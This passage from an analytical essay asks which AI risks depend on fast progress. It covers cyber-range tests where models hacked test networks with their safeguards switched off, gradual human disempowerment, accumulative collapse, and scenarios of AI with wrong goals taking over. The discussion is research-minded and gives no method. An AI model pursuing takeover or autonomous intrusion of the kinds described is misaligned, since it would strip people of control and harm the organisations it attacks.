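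The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

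These results don't show that the Astra models can break into any company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Other tests suggest that part of the jump from never to always came from the threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, success rose from 17 to 39 per cent at the "hard" level, and neither model solved any at the level above. Both rates roughly doubled, which is a large improvement but not a jump from never to always. These results don't show that the underlying progress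 was linear, since a threshold makes steady and accelerating progress look equally sudden.

Progress can also continue after a model has crossed the threshold without showing up in its success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra could not improve on its predecessor's perfect record, but Constantin reports that Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours instead of 42.6 and cost $168 instead of $429.

In principle, people can prepare for a threshold if they know how fast AI is improving and where the threshold is, but the threshold is often harder to determine. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, with advice from the country's cyber security agency, and its chief executive said they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Linear progress makes future capability easier to predict, but it doesn't show which level of capability will defeat a given defence.

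### Does value grow faster than intelligence?

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman claims that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He also writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If both claims are right, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence, and each addition multiplies the value by more than the last one did. For example, successive additions might multiply the value by 2, then 4, then 8.

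| Resources | Intelligence | Value | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 64 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 32,768 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 2.1 million | 2.1 |

Value grows super-exponentially throughout, but an investor's returns would fall for the first three steps and would not recover to the starting ratio until the sixth. Altman's claim is therefore hard to refute with a few years of disappointing returns, which benefits him because he has to raise the money.

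The first half of the claim, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, has good support if we measure intelligence by test scores or loss, since scaling laws show nearly equal gains from each tenfold increase in compute. Neil Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in older fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting, where exponentially more computing power brought roughly linear improvements. But the time horizon of OpenAI's models has grown about as fast as the company's compute, so the relationship isn't logarithmic on that measure.

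We can avoid this problem by comparing resources directly with value, leaving out intelligence. Altman's two statements together imply that each 1 per cent increase in resources raises value by a larger percentage than the one before. Revenue is a rough measure of value. In 80,000 Hours' figures for leading AI companies, revenue has grown by about 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in compute. With the lower estimate of revenue growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it has grown by about 0.9 per cent. Neither figure shows that the percentage is rising, as Altman's statements imply. Revenue may also understate value, because prices are falling quickly. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year.

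Weak-link models give Altman's claim some theoretical support, although economists mostly use them to argue that growth will be slow. In Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of one half, making a share s of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Suppose each equal gain in intelligence lets AI take over another quarter of the economy. Output goes from 1 to 1.33, then 2, then 4, and the fourth gain removes the limit on output. Each gain is worth more than the last because fewer human tasks remain to limit output. But nobody has shown that equal gains in intelligence take over equal shares of the economy. The last quarter might include nursing, negotiation and building work, and take far longer than the first three.

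If Altman is right, the world could change explosively even if AI's intelligence grows only linearly. Resources would still be compounding, however, because he assumes that linear growth in intelligence comes from multiplying them repeatedly.

### Losing control gradually

Thresholds and rising value both produce fast change from steady progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power slowly, without any AI plotting against them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without people.

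In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want in order to earn that money. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive. Even harmful ideologies have been limited in how far they could go, because a movement that destroys its own followers usually dies out.

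AI could remove each of these restraints without any sudden jump in capability. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive, and if it automates its police, they won't refuse orders. An ideology that AI systems spread could survive even if it were disastrous for humans.

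One remedy is to use one part of society to correct another. For example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the burden to the government, which would then support its citizens instead of depending on them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence the government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes between relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or eventually food. If labour's share of American GDP fell by 1.5 percentage points a year, it would take forty years to go from 60 per cent to zero, and no single year would look like a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, warns that "gradual" may still mean only a few years, as "slow" does in "slow takeoff".

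Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the humans who own the capital. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax any income that AI does earn. People with money will also still decide which culture to pay for. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves be disempowered if truthful AI advisers warned them what was about to happen.

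So he expects instead that either AI will have the wrong goals, which is the familiar problem, or a small group of people will end up with power. He guesses that it's about a tenth as likely as those outcomes that all humans will lose power even though AI is well aligned.

His argument is convincing for people who own a lot, but most people own little besides their ability to work. For them, it may not matter much whether the power goes to AI systems or to a few hundred shareholders. Davidson accepts that power could shift this way without anyone deliberately seizing it, and that this makes it different from a coup.

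Good advice may also not be enough for the powerful. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author gives the example of neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. Smarter diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or invent cleverer threats. He is unsure which, and thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

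Davidson also objects that people could watch gradual disempowerment happening, understand it better than we do now, and respond with the help of powerful AI, whereas a takeover or a coup may be obvious only once it is too late. That is a good reason to worry less about the slow version than the fast one. But climate change has been slow and well understood for decades, and governments have still not stopped it, because each country and company gains from its own emissions. Countries and companies have the same kind of incentive to replace people with AI.

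People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects different countries to take different paths. But he thinks the social conflict AI provokes could itself be the most serious disruption.

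Striking works only while employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's power to resist shrinks along with their economic role, so they have to use it early. A forty-year decline gives them much more time to do that than a four-year one. But people rarely riot over a loss of 1.5 percentage points in a year, so slower progress also gives them less provocation to resist. We don't know which effect is stronger.

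Gradual loss of control calls for different remedies than a sudden takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and caused by many AI systems together. Much of the protection therefore depends on how society uses AI and whether people can still meet their needs, rather than on the design of any one model.

### Small harms that add up

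Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to disaster. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. In her accumulative hypothesis, this risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI turning on its makers.

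Her example is set in 2040. By then AI has flooded public debate with convincing fakes, eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs and made mass surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have coped, but in this one financial markets collapse, people don't trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

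This is a threshold too, because the damage is gradual but the collapse is sudden. Steady harm can lead to collapse only if it is faster than repair. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and each year AI reduces that capacity by 5 while courts, regulators and engineers restore 3. The society can survive a shock of 60 for the first twenty years but not after that. If the damage comes twice as fast and repairs don't speed up, the safe period is under six years. If the damage comes half as fast, repairs keep up and the society doesn't weaken.

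Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, a local outbreak that became a global crisis. But the pandemic is weak evidence for an unrecoverable collapse, because most economies recovered within a few years and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines. Her argument better supports the milder claim she also mentions, that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one.

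Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is realistic, and wants regulators to share data across sectors and look for early warnings, much as financial regulators do. That seems worthwhile even if her scenario is unlikely. But she doesn't estimate where the critical thresholds are, so regulators would know that things were getting worse but not how close they were to collapse.

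### When compounding left time to adjust

Exponential progress can be fairly safe if it is slow. American income per person has grown about twentyfold in 150 years, but each doubling took about 35 years. Societies often adjusted to such growth late and painfully. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. Two generations of children had worked in such mills by the time Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, but Parliament could still correct the mistake.

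Computing power compounded quickly, and institutions were slow to respond. The United States passed its main law against hacking in 1986, fifteen years after the first microprocessor, when chips were already more than a hundred times as powerful. Little went permanently wrong, because few computers controlled anything that could cause a disaster. Compounding growth does little irreversible harm as long as every level of capability it passes through is fairly harmless. With nuclear weapons, the danger came from a discovery rather than from decades of compounding growth in explosives. The Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bombs of the time.

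The philosopher David Thorstad thinks AI is unlikely to depart from this history in the way some people fear. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This would require very fast growth, sustained for a long time. Thorstad doubts it because good ideas get harder to find, one part of a system that can't be improved can hold back the rest, physical resources are limited, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't provide it.

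Thorstad is right that a feedback loop alone doesn't show there will be an explosion, but one could still happen even if ideas get harder to find and growth has distant limits. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes some acceleration less extraordinary than it was when he wrote, though a doubling is far from the sustained growth he has in mind.

Even if Thorstad is right, much of the danger remains. A machine that improves by 50 Elo points a year will still overtake the human champion. Companies will still replace workers with cheaper AI, and a government with obedient robots will still need its citizens less. His argument counts mainly against risks that require AI to become vastly more intelligent than people quickly.

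### Which risks depend on speed?

We can sort the risks by asking what would happen to each if AI reached the same capabilities in thirty years of steady progress instead of three years of accelerating progress. The table lists a rough judgement for each risk.

| Risk | Dependence on speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small project overtakes the rest of the world | Needs acceleration | At a steady pace, rivals have years to copy it |
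| A head start of a few months grows into dominance | Needs acceleration | Under linear growth the relative lead shrinks |
| AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable between two releases | Nearly always needs acceleration | Steady progress would have to be extremely fast to skip the stages in between |
| AI with the wrong goals takes over | Speed makes it worse | People have less time to find and fix faults |
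| Criminals use AI for cyberattacks or new pathogens | Speed makes it worse | Defenders have less time to prepare |
| Insiders use exclusive access to the best AI to seize power | Speed makes it worse | The same delay before release gives them a bigger advantage |
| Mass unemployment | Speed makes it worse | Fewer workers can retire or retrain before their jobs go |
| Small harms add up to a collapse | Speed makes it worse | Damage outpaces repair |
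| People lose influence because nobody needs their work | Mostly indifferent | Employers and governments have the same incentives either way |
| A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI | Mostly indifferent | The ruler needs enough machines, not fast progress |

People who disagree about AI would place some of these outcomes differently in the table. If Yudkowsky is right that weaker systems can't teach us how to control the first truly dangerous one, a takeover belongs closer to the bottom, because extra decades would help only if people could solve the problem through theory alone. Davidson would probably move the loss of influence up, since he expects people to respond if they have time. Mass unemployment also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, so fast progress in the lab may not bring it much sooner.

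Slowing AI down would help least with the last two risks. A law against putting armed robots under one person's command would be useful however fast AI improves. So would the measurements Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions.
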